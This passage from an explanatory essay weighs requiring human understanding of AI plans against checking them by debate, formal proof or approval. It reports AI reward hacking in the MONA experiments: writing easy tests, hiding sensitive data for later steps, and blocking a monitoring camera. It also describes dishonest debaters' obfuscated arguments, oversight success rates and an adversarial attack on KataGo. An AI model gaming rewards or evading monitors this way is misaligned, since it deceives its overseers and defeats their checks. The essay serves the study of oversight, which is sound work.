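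The difference comes from tabular foundation models, large networks that train on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial, before they see the user's data. They read the user's table, including the known outcomes, and predict the missing ones without further training. On the later leaderboard, *TabPFN-3* (May 2026) has a rating of 1,626, *TabFM* (September 2026) has 1,781, and the current leader, Kumo-Tabular, has 1,957. These models' predictions depend on every row of the table at once, so nobody can write them down as a short sum.

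Some of this lead might disappear in practice. Cheng and colleagues also report results from BeyondArena, a set of 142 datasets that includes tests on later dates and on new groups of people. Kumo-Tabular leads CatBoost there by 236 points at classification and 316 at predicting numbers, compared with 557 on TabArena. Ratings from different leaderboards aren't strictly comparable, and BeyondArena has no EBM entry. Still, BeyondArena is closer than TabArena to the situation of a business that forecasts next year's orders from last year's.

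These numbers give some support to both Breiman and Rudin. Breiman invented the random forest, a leading black box in 2001. The best EBM, which is interpretable, now beats the best random forest on TabArena by 1,254 to 1,173. But black boxes have improved too, and over the past year or so they have improved faster. Rudin's view holds up well for noisy problems with a few informative inputs, but as a general claim about tabular data it looks weaker than it did in 2025.

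### Images and text

A single pixel means nothing to a person, so a sum of one curve per pixel would be both useless as an explanation and inaccurate. Interpretable image models therefore use larger pieces. *This Looks Like That* (2019), by Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, including Rudin, describes a network that identifies a bird's species by comparing parts of the photo with parts of its training photos. It might match the bird's head to the head of a clay-colored sparrow. Its accuracy was comparable to that of an ordinary network of the same kind. People can follow the comparison, but they have to trust the layers that determine which parts look alike.

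For text, the loss is much larger. A model that adds up a score for each word can sort film reviews into positive and negative fairly well, but it ignores word order. No model that a person could follow from input to output can write, translate or answer questions nearly as well as a large language model. Anyone who required such a model would have to give up most of what language models do.

### From predictions to plans

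There are several reasons why these results about predictions might not carry over to plans.

Noise can hide the better plan's advantage without reducing it. Suppose the best warehouse plan would save €1 million a year on average, and the best plan the directors can understand would save €800,000. Fuel prices might raise or lower these savings by €500,000 in any given year. The directors will find it hard to tell from one year's accounts which plan was better. But if luck affects both plans equally, choosing the second still loses them €200,000 a year on average.

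Small differences in accuracy can also add up over a long sequence of actions. If one wrong step ruins a plan of 100 steps, a program that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds about 90% of the time, while one that is right 99% of the time succeeds only about 37% of the time. On a benchmark that scores each step separately, the two would differ by only 0.9 percentage points.

The directors also need to know what would happen if they changed something, and they can't necessarily learn that from an interpretable model. The EBM's curve for driver experience might slope downward only because the company gives its veterans the easiest routes. Sending veterans on the hardest routes might then achieve much less than the directors would expect from the curve.

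The idea behind Rashomon sets does apply to plans, though. There are usually many good ways to drive across a city, and at least one is probably easy to explain. Some problems are more like opening a safe, where only one combination works and getting most of the digits right doesn't help. If business plans are mostly like driving across a city, the directors can find an understandable plan that is almost as good as the best one, but they may not find one if the best plans depend on dozens of details all fitting together.

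The closest experiments involve control policies, which are rules that choose an action in each situation. Abhinav Verma and colleagues, in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), trained a neural network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for a short, readable program that drove in a similar way. The program drove more slowly than the network, but it drove more smoothly and handled new tracks better.

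In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama had decision trees imitate a trained network, giving most weight to situations where a wrong action would do the most damage. One tree learned a simplified version of the video game Pong, and the researchers proved that it never loses.

These are easy tasks by current standards. The programs also receive tidy inputs, such as the position of the ball, and each decision depends on only a few numbers. These examples show that a readable policy can be good enough for a small problem, but they don't show that one exists for running a company or designing a particle accelerator. The Pong tree's simple form also lets a computer check every case, so the proof doesn't depend on anyone reading the tree or understanding why it wins.

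## The view that checking a plan can replace understanding it

The proof about the Pong tree suggests a way to avoid the drawbacks of requiring that people understand an AI's plans. If people can score plans reliably with a method like this proof, they can drop the requirement and let the AI carry out any plan that scores high enough.

Let E be the set of plans in S that the owner can score reliably. Under the looser rule, the owner loses the highest V(p) in S minus the highest V(p) in E. How much owners gain by switching to this rule depends on how many of the best plans people can score but can't understand. Christiano is fairly optimistic about this, but John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, is not.

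### Approval from a person with AI helpers

An AI with the goal of raising profits takes whatever action it expects to raise them. Christiano proposed an alternative, the approval-directed agent. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he defines it as an AI that picks the action its operator would consider best "upon reflection". A practical version works like this:

1. The AI predicts how a person would score each possible action and picks the one with the highest prediction.
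2. Most of the time, it simply carries out that action.
3. Occasionally, at random, it sends a description of the action to the person for review.
4. The person looks for faults in the action, with help from as many AI assistants as they like. The assistants follow the same procedure.
5. The person gives the action a score between −1 and 1, and the AI learns from the score.

Since reviews are rare, they needn't slow the work down much. The AI can't predict when one is coming, so it has to choose every action as if a person might score it.

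The weakness of relying on a person's approval is that the AI acts only on ideas that look good to both of them. If an amateur chess player scores the AI's moves, it will play moves that amateurs like. So when the judge has no help, requiring approval works much like requiring understanding, and limits the AI about as much.

Christiano's remedy is to improve the judge along with the AI. In a process called iterated distillation and amplification, developers repeatedly strengthen the overseer with AI help, then train a new AI to match the stronger overseer. It starts with a person working alone, who trains a modest AI and then uses copies of it as assistants while judging a slightly better one. Approval is one candidate for a step in this process. In the thread about strategy-stealing, Christiano wrote that it isn't meant to produce an AI that exceeds its overseer.

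Christiano held approval-directed AI to a demanding standard. It should be able to do any task that other AI can do, at a cost that isn't much higher. He also saw that requiring human understanding might badly hurt performance. For example, it's much easier to train a drone by seeing how well it flies than to have it explain to an operator why each motor command was right.

### Settling a large claim piece by piece

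An AI assistant can help people judge work they could never have done themselves. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, gives an example in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If an AI writes a large program, a human reviewer will probably miss many subtle bugs. But if a second AI points out a possible bug, the reviewer can check whether it's real much more easily than they could have found it.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method based on this idea. One AI proposes an answer and another argues against it. They take turns making short statements, and a person decides who won. Both AIs are trained to win. The researchers hope that lies are harder to defend than to expose, which would make honesty the best strategy.

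Here is how the furniture company's directors might use a debate to check the warehouse plan, with made-up numbers:

1. The proposer claims that the move will save at least €1 million a year. It will save €900,000 on transport and €400,000 on rent, and add €300,000 in new costs.
2. The opponent accepts the rent and the new costs but disputes the transport figure.
3. The proposer breaks that figure down. Northern deliveries will get 2.4 million km shorter in total and southern ones 600,000 km longer, which leaves a saving of 1.8 million km at €0.50 each.
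4. The opponent disputes only the 10,000 northern deliveries that go to the coast. The proposer had assumed that each of them would be 80 km shorter.
5. The opponent says they will be only 20 km shorter, because trucks have to drive around an estuary.
6. The directors look at a road map and see that the opponent is right.

The correction removes 600,000 km, or €300,000. The move would still save €700,000 a year, so the claim fails, although the directors might still want to move. They never looked at the rent or any of the other deliveries. They relied on the opponent to dispute whatever was wrong.

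People could understand this plan without a debate, but the procedure also works for much bigger plans. If each claim splits into ten smaller ones, six rounds are enough to get from a plan that rests on a million facts to a single fact.

A debate can still go wrong if the opponent can't find the error. Beth Barnes's *Debate update* (2020) described "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest AI gives a long argument containing a mistake that neither AI can locate. Even if the opponent is sure that something is wrong, the judge can't tell the argument from a sound one that the opponent refuses to accept.

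Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) offer a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In their version of debate, the opponent gives a probability for each piece of the argument instead of having to find the false one. They proved that an honest AI can then win with about as much computing as a dishonest one needs. But the proof assumes that small errors in these probabilities don't change the overall verdict much. That seems reasonable for the warehouse's transport costs, which are a sum of many small amounts, but less so for a plan that works only if dozens of details fit together exactly.

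### Why checking can be easier than finding

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives Sudoku as an example of a task where checking is easy. A puzzle can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of factoring the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second.

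Computer scientists put problems like these in a class called NP. Roughly, a problem is in NP if every yes answer has evidence a computer can check quickly. The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can also find the answer to every such problem quickly.

NP is a weak argument for optimism about checking plans, because the class includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check. For some other tasks, checking a solution is harder than producing one. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether it stops. An owner could sensibly reject any program that isn't obviously fine and ask for a simpler one, but some of the rejected programs may have been the best.

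Interactive proofs are more encouraging, because they let a weak checker verify things that no short piece of evidence could show. Suppose an AI claims that two jars of paint have different colors, and a color-blind director can't see any difference. The director hides the jars, swaps them or leaves them alone at random, and asks the AI whether they switched places. If the colors are the same, the AI can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the director is almost certain that the colors differ, without seeing the difference.

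In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that this kind of questioning lets a checker with limited time verify the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an enormous amount of time. Irving and colleagues showed that debate can in theory handle the same class of problems, which includes determining who can force a win in many board games. One AI claims that a move wins, the other picks the reply it thinks is best, and they play on until the game ends. The judge only has to look at the final position.

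Debate seems to help with Wei Dai's chess example, since a person who can't find a good move can still see who got checkmated. However, the theorems about debate assume that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge can correctly decide the last step. That step may be harder to judge in a business plan, because a company that closes its warehouse can't go back and try the other options.

### When buyers don't know what to check

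In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Christiano to Christiano's belief that solutions are generally easy to check. He puts the chance that this is basically right at approximately zero.

Wentworth's evidence comes from things around his house, such as a keyboard, a desk and a refrigerator. He expects that if he researched one of them in depth, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Since buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects that people who hand over research to AI will likewise get work that looks good but is bad in ways they didn't know to look for.

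In the comments, Wentworth argues that most real-world problems aren't in NP. He can't write down a formal test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him, given what he values in the long run. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a refrigerator was the best one, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about his values.

He also imagines a company where 100 people each make one part of a product that works only if every part does. The company can't afford to test it many times. If the product fails, a worker can't tell whether they made their own part properly. So people can't always judge a decision even after seeing the results.

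Some replies question how much these faults matter. One commenter says that when they learn more about popular products, they mostly discover clever ideas they hadn't known about. A refrigerator with hidden faults can still be a great purchase for someone who could never have built one. This commenter also thinks a sensible overseer would expect some AIs to be misaligned and would give them tasks that are easy to check. Another commenter thinks a good reviewer will send back work that is too hard to follow, so the dangerous cases are those where the reviewer feels sure but is wrong, which they expect to be rare.

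Christiano has made a similar point about software. It may be very hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, but it's usually easy to check somebody's claim to have found one. However, owners who approve a plan need to know that it has no serious flaws, and a list of flaws that AI has found and fixed doesn't prove that. The list is good evidence only if the AI would probably have found any others. That depends on how capable the AI is and whether it searches as well as it can.

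If Wentworth is right, E is smaller than it looks. Directors may think they can score a whole plan when they can score only the parts they thought to ask about. They then lose money on bad plans with high scores, and the cost formula leaves out this loss. They can protect themselves by approving only plans that are easy to check, but then they give up many other plans.

### What happened in mathematics in 2026

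Mathematics is the best case for Christiano's side. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody understands it. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which comes with Mathlib, a large library of formalized mathematics. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language for precise definitions, statements and proofs. Taylor writes that recent AI lets mathematicians check their own papers in Lean.

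If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions, no matter who wrote the proof or how long it is. A bug in the checker could undermine this, and Lean has had one, but that is a much smaller worry than every step of every proof.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. A post on the mathematics blog Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

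Sometimes the statement itself is very long. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The definitions that give the theorem its meaning take up about 5,600 lines of code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem with them.

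The same post discusses the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with some Lean code, so mathematicians have to check more than half of them in other ways. Three papers had a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that the code covered the conjecture itself.

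A computer can verify a proof before anyone understands it. One of OpenAI's papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote the day after the release that the proof had a Lean certificate, but that people seemed to have understood almost none of the new proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She said the paper "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics".

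In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 600 days to finish.

Experts have quickly come to understand some of the other proofs. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is, roughly, that when every variable in a certain kind of formula can be 0 or 1, at least one variable has a substantial influence on the result. It implies that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about mostly random data with vastly fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need. In early November, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof it had obtained with an internal Claude model.

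Within days of the announcement, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had written an exposition for other researchers. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof of his own conjecture. It was still evaluable for him, and he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and other experts had understood it.

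The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. According to Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), most researchers believed no method could do much better than about n² steps for n numbers. An internal Anthropic model found a way to do it in about n^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the steps, ignoring everything else that affects speed. Researchers cared about the result because it refuted a conjecture they had used as the basis for many other results.

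The model's proof was hard to read, so Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams rewrote it as *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). The model had invented things it could have cited and used more algebra than it needed. The two researchers also found a version of its method that doesn't rely on random choices.

Vassilevska Williams and a student had tried the central idea years earlier but hadn't found the ingredient needed to make it work. When she gave two public Claude models the student's notes from 2023 and some older papers, each reached the key step after two prompts. Without the notes, each failed three times. So in this case a superhuman result was very close to what people already understood.

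Simpler proofs can also appear later. In late October, Anthropic and OpenAI both posted disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), another conjecture about how slow certain computations have to be. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a simpler disproof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

If mathematicians had refused to use any theorem until somebody understood its proof, they would have had to wait a few weeks for the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem and perhaps much longer for the Riemann hypothesis. The harm would mostly have been delay. But famous problems attract many experts, while the rest of OpenAI's manuscripts may have to wait a long time for a careful human reader. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) warns against formalizing everything as quickly as possible, because doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

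### A conference that requires authors to understand their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires every paper submitted for 2027 to have a video in which an author explains it. This is close to requiring that an author understand the paper.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* explains that AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. The program committee worried about too many submissions, more mediocre papers, and talks by authors who can't answer basic questions. The two previous conferences each received around 800 submissions. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for this one, and STOC's public list has 1,665.

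According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to be visible and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. If the authors don't upload a video, STOC treats the paper as withdrawn.

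The committee's 99 members adopted the rules after "intense debates". One objection is that the rules could exclude an important, correct theorem because no author can explain it, even if Lean has checked every step. A polished speaker could also memorize an explanation that AI wrote, while someone who understands the proof well might explain it badly. STOC lets authors ask for exceptions, which may help people who have trouble giving talks.

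Making a video also takes time. Sophie Huiberts, an optimization researcher, writes in *The STOC Video* (2026) that she spends about half a week on each of hers, though she likes making them and wants every conference to have them. STOC has asked for public videos since 2020, but the new ones are private and don't need to look good, so most authors can probably spend less time on them.

The rule does less harm to mathematics than it would to a company. Authors have to post their papers publicly before submitting them, so if STOC rejects a correct proof, other researchers can still read and use it. The authors lose a publication and the conference loses a talk, whereas a company that rejects a plan loses everything the plan would have achieved.

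### Plans with no proof checker

Before anyone could run Lean on the furniture company's plan, the directors would have to write down, in a formal language, how customers, drivers and fuel prices behave and what counts as a good result. An error in that description could make the proof worthless, just as zero did in the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Insisting on formal proofs can also reduce performance. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, doubts that hand-written software that people can verify will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Owners who accepted only provably correct systems might give up more performance than owners who accepted only plans they understood.

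Without a proof checker, people have to rely on judgment, and AI isn't yet a reliable judge of open-ended plans. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for random guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

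With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so the models may be more alike than these scores suggest. The "right" answers are also experts' opinions, not the results of doing the research. Even so, the scores show no sign of an improvement like the large one newer models have made over older ones at proving theorems. If an AI assistant can't tell which of two research plans is better, it won't be much help to a person who can't judge the plans alone.

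Debate might get more out of the same models, since a judge who hears both sides can learn things that neither the judge nor a single adviser would have brought up. In the 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues, a simple program had to recognize handwritten digits from six pixels. It got 59% right when the pixels were chosen at random, and 89% when two debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal.

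In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But these judges mainly lacked information, which a debater can quote. The particle accelerator's owner lacks the ability to follow the physics, which is much harder for a debater to supply.

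Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, they had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games and rated both sides with Elo scores. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest model was 400 points above the original overseer, even when models of intermediate strength helped to bridge the gap:

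| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 52% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 14% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10% |
| Wargames | 9% |

The rates fell further as the gap widened. Debate did by far the best, but it still failed about half the time. These are estimates from simple games, and better training could improve them. Developers can also train the stronger model to write answers that a weaker one can check.

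Owners can go on approving plans they don't understand if people and their assistants get better at checking plans as fast as the AI gets better at making them. If the checkers fall behind, a growing share of the AI's best plans will have scores that nobody can trust. Careful owners will have to reject those plans too, so the looser rule will help them little in the areas where AI is furthest ahead.

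## The view that understanding repays its cost

If people and their assistants can't reliably check an AI's plans, owners who drop the comprehension requirement will approve some bad ones. The requirement might prevent enough of these mistakes to make up for the good plans it excludes. Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, was making a similar case by the early 1980s. He wanted the knowledge in machines to stay within a "human window", meaning a form that people can follow.

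### Chess tables and a steel mill

At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Kenneth Thompson of Bell Labs presented a chess program that defended with a king and rook against a king and queen. Thompson had worked out the best move in every position and stored the results in a table of about 4 million entries. The side with the queen can nearly always force a win, and masters normally manage it against human opponents. But two international masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to beat the program. They wanted to know the main ideas behind its defense, but nobody could tell them because the table contained only positions and moves.

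Van Emden and Vellino explain in *From Chinese Room to Human Window* that Michie wanted people to be able to understand a program's method and carry it out themselves. Anyone can look up a move in Thompson's table, but the entry gives no reason for it. If a program knows only the rules and searches every line of play to the end, its method is easy to understand, but nobody can remember that many moves. The human window lies between these extremes. A program within the window might split the ending into stages, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board, and search only a few moves ahead in each stage.

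Michie thought that inscrutable programs could do real damage in industry. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens let a computer control a rolling mill and kept human operators to step in if something went wrong. The operators couldn't understand what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working well. Later they learned to stand back, and failed to act when they should have stepped in. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, writes that productivity fell below that of mills with traditional controls.

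Bainbridge (1983) described a more general problem with leaving people to handle only abnormal cases. These cases demand the most skill, but operators who rarely run the plant themselves get little practice. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took more than two hours to realize that a valve had jammed open. Their control panel was badly organized and had hundreds of alarms, so the accident is better evidence for clear displays than for rejecting plans that people can't understand.

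Machine learning made Michie's worry more pressing. Michie's *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985) describes how Ross Quinlan used 715 example positions to train a decision tree for another chess ending. The tree had to recognize positions where one side could soon win a knight or give checkmate. It ran five times faster than the best program Quinlan could write by hand, but a chess master who looked at it could not understand it ("a total blackout").

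Shapiro, who worked with Michie in Edinburgh, found a way to make such trees readable. A chess expert first splits the problem into smaller ones, and the computer then learns a short rule for each. Shapiro tried this on an ending with 209,718 positions, in which a king and a pawn about to become a queen face a king and rook. Nine small trees classified every position correctly, so the understandable version lost no accuracy, although the expert had to do more work.

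People can also learn from a readable rule. Michie reports that a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, wrote rules for diagnosing soybean diseases that were right in 83% of new cases. Rules that a computer learned from 307 examples were right more than 99% of the time. Jacobsen improved his own rules to 93%, then gave up and adopted the computer's rules.

However, human experts often can't explain their decisions either. Michie's laboratory found that the more complex a skill was, the less of it experts could put into words. A company that required a full explanation from its best logistics manager might lose some of that manager's best ideas.

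### Can the machine teach its user?

By 1988, Michie had a stricter test. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes his three levels of machine learning. A weak learner gets better at its task as it sees more data. A strong learner also writes down what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches people what it has learned, so that they do better than they could by studying the data alone.

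The furniture company could use this test before approving a warehouse plan. It could ask the directors to predict how the savings would change if fuel prices doubled, then explain the plan and ask them similar questions. If their predictions don't improve, they probably haven't learned much from the explanation, even if they say they found it convincing.

In the first successful demonstration, people couldn't work out a rule about relationships from examples, but could apply it after reading the computer's definition. This supports the hope that people can understand more plans than they could have invented. But explanations can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Lun Ai and colleagues taught people to play simple two-person games. Compared with people who learned on their own, those given a suitably simple rule by a computer did significantly better,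 and those given a rule that was too demanding did significantly worse.

Language models can turn a technical rule into fluent prose, but people may still not learn the rule from it. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for choosing which examples to learn from.

### How a bad plan gets the highest score

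Requiring plans to be understandable can also help by removing those that only look good. The AI's scores are estimates, so the plan with the highest score among thousands is likely to be one it has overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose the furniture company's AI has found 1,000 warehouse plans that nobody can understand. Twenty of them would save €1 million a year, and the other 980 would lose €200,000 a year. The AI scores the good plans correctly, but it also gives 49 of the bad ones a score of €1 million. It can't tell these 69 plans apart, so it picks one at random. On average, the company gains:

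(20 × €1,000,000 − 49 × €200,000) / 69 ≈ €148,000 a year

The best plan the directors can understand would save €600,000 a year, and they have checked the reasons for it. The best plan of all would save €1 million, so the cost of the requirement, as defined at the start, is €400,000. But the AI can't reliably find the €1 million plan, and by insisting on a plan they understand, the directors are about €452,000 a year better off on average.

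A better AI would change this result. If it overestimated only 10 of the bad plans, a free choice would also bring in €600,000 a year on average. If it overestimated fewer than 10, the company would earn less with the requirement than without it.

The optimizer's curse alone doesn't justify the requirement. If the AI's errors are just as large for plans people understand as for plans they don't, the plan with the highest score is usually still the best choice, even though it will probably turn out worse than its score. Removing plans then only gives the owner fewer options. The requirement helps if the AI makes larger errors about plans people can't understand, or if people find errors while trying to understand a plan.

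Even then, an owner could reduce the scores of inscrutable plans instead of banning them. In a simple statistical model, where true values and errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a plan's value is:

average value + w × (score − average value)

Here w is the variance of the plans' true values divided by the variance of their scores, so larger scoring errors mean a smaller w. If the average plan is worth nothing, a plan's estimated value is its score times w. An inscrutable plan with a score of €1.2 million and a w of 0.4 is worth about €480,000, while an understandable plan with a score of €700,000 and a w of 0.9 is worth about €630,000, so the owner should choose the understandable one. But if the inscrutable plan had a score of €2 million, it would be worth about €800,000, and a ban on inscrutable plans would exclude the better plan.

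A ban makes more sense when owners don't know how large the AI's errors are or suspect that it inflates some scores on purpose, because they then have no good way to choose w.

### Rewarding steps that people can judge in advance

A requirement that applies only after the AI has found its plans doesn't stop it from learning bad strategies. *MONA* (Farquhar et al., 2025) proposes a training method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, that aims to keep the AI from learning one such strategy, multi-step reward hacking. In multi-step reward hacking, an AI takes a series of actions that earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't want.

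In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI learns to choose the action that leads to the highest total reward, including rewards that come much later:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. An early action can therefore receive credit for a good result many steps later, even if nobody understands how the action helped.

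MONA ignores the later rewards. At each step, the AI learns to maximize the sum of only two numbers:

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The AI can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only as far as the overseer can foresee. If a strategy works for reasons the overseer can't see, the AI gets no extra reward for it, so training doesn't encourage it.

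The researchers tested this in three kinds of environment. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded the model when its program passed the tests, so it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, an overseer judged the tests separately, and the model gained nothing by making its next task easier. The model trained with MONA wrote better programs, even though ordinary training produced higher measured rewards.

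Another environment involved loan applications. The model was supposed to avoid using sensitive information about applicants, but it could earn more reward by hiding that information in its text for use in the next step. In the third, an agent pushed boxes into a hole on a simulated grid monitored by a camera, and it could collect extra reward by blocking the camera's view. Ordinary training led to the unwanted strategy in all three environments, and MONA largely prevented it.

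The tasks are small and artificial, and two of them have only two steps. MONA also does little to prevent actions that immediately look good to the overseer but are actually bad. The researchers consider these single-step hacks easier to deal with.

MONA performs worse when the overseer has poor foresight. Suppose the agent has to push a box away from the hole to get it around a wall. An overseer who looks only one step ahead will disapprove, and the agent won't learn to do it. Similarly, an agent wouldn't learn a business strategy that loses money for two years before it makes a profit if the directors couldn't see why it would work. The comprehension requirement reduces performance in much the same way, although under MONA an overseer can approve a step without understanding everything about it.

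### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

An AI can be far better than people at a task and still make mistakes that a beginner would notice. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat it at ordinary Go.

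The most reliable attack gets KataGo to build a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring, and KataGo acts as if the ring is safe until it's too late to save it. The attack worked even when KataGo considered roughly 10 million positions per move. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

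KataGo's developer tried to fix the problem by adding positions from these attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that, after an update in February 2024, the researchers trained a new attacker that used a larger, oblong ring. It still won 56% of its games when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. The researchers also tried defenses of their own, including a different kind of neural network, but newly trained attackers beat them all.

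If a person had needed to understand each of KataGo's moves, they would probably have noticed this mistake during a game. A competent amateur who asked why the ring was safe could have counted the empty points around it and seen that it wasn't. But people had studied the moves of superhuman Go programs for years without discovering the general weakness. They understood it only after a program found it. This is also evidence for Christiano's hope that AI can help people find faults they would have missed.

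The same amateur would reject many excellent moves. Suppose KataGo wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against people who know the trick, while a version with a human reviewer wins 80% against both. The reviewer then improves the overall results only if more than about one in five opponents know the trick. These numbers are made up, but a company likewise has more to gain from understanding its AI's plans if competitors are looking for ways to exploit them.

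### When human review makes results worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known evidence against human review. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone, though they did better than people without AI.

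The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people made its results worse by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the team 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the team 90%.

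To improve on the AI, people have to know when to overrule it. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews are probably also bad at telling which of the AI's answers are wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's answers made no significant difference to how well teams of people and AI did. This gives us less reason to hope that explanations will help people decide when to trust AI.

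These results may not carry over to the comprehension requirement. Most of the experiments involved short decisions, and few gave people time to learn why a complicated plan should work. Teams seemed to do better at creative tasks, but far fewer experiments tested those. The experiments also predate today's models. Since AI now outperforms people at many more tasks, leaving final decisions to people may well worsen results more than it did then.

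People can improve a decision even when they are weaker judges than the AI. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) combined people's and language models' predictions about neuroscience results, giving more weight to confident answers. The combined predictions beat the models' alone, even though people were worse at the task. For example, an AI might think there is a 55% chance that plan A is better than plan B, while a person feels sure that B is better. If the person is usually right when they feel sure, and makes different kinds of mistakes from the AI, B may be the better choice. Human-computer chess teams once benefited from a similar mix of strengths. But the people in these cases contributed evidence and didn't have a veto.

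Whether a veto pays depends on how many bad plans it stops, how many good ones it stops, and how much money is at stake in each case. The average gain per proposed plan is:

(share of bad plans × chance of rejecting a bad plan × loss avoided) − (share of good plans × chance of rejecting a good plan × profit given up)

Suppose the directors reject 60% of bad plans and 10% of good ones, and that each good plan would earn €1 million:

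| Share of the AI's plans that are good | Loss from a bad plan | Average effect of the veto, per plan |
|---|---|---|
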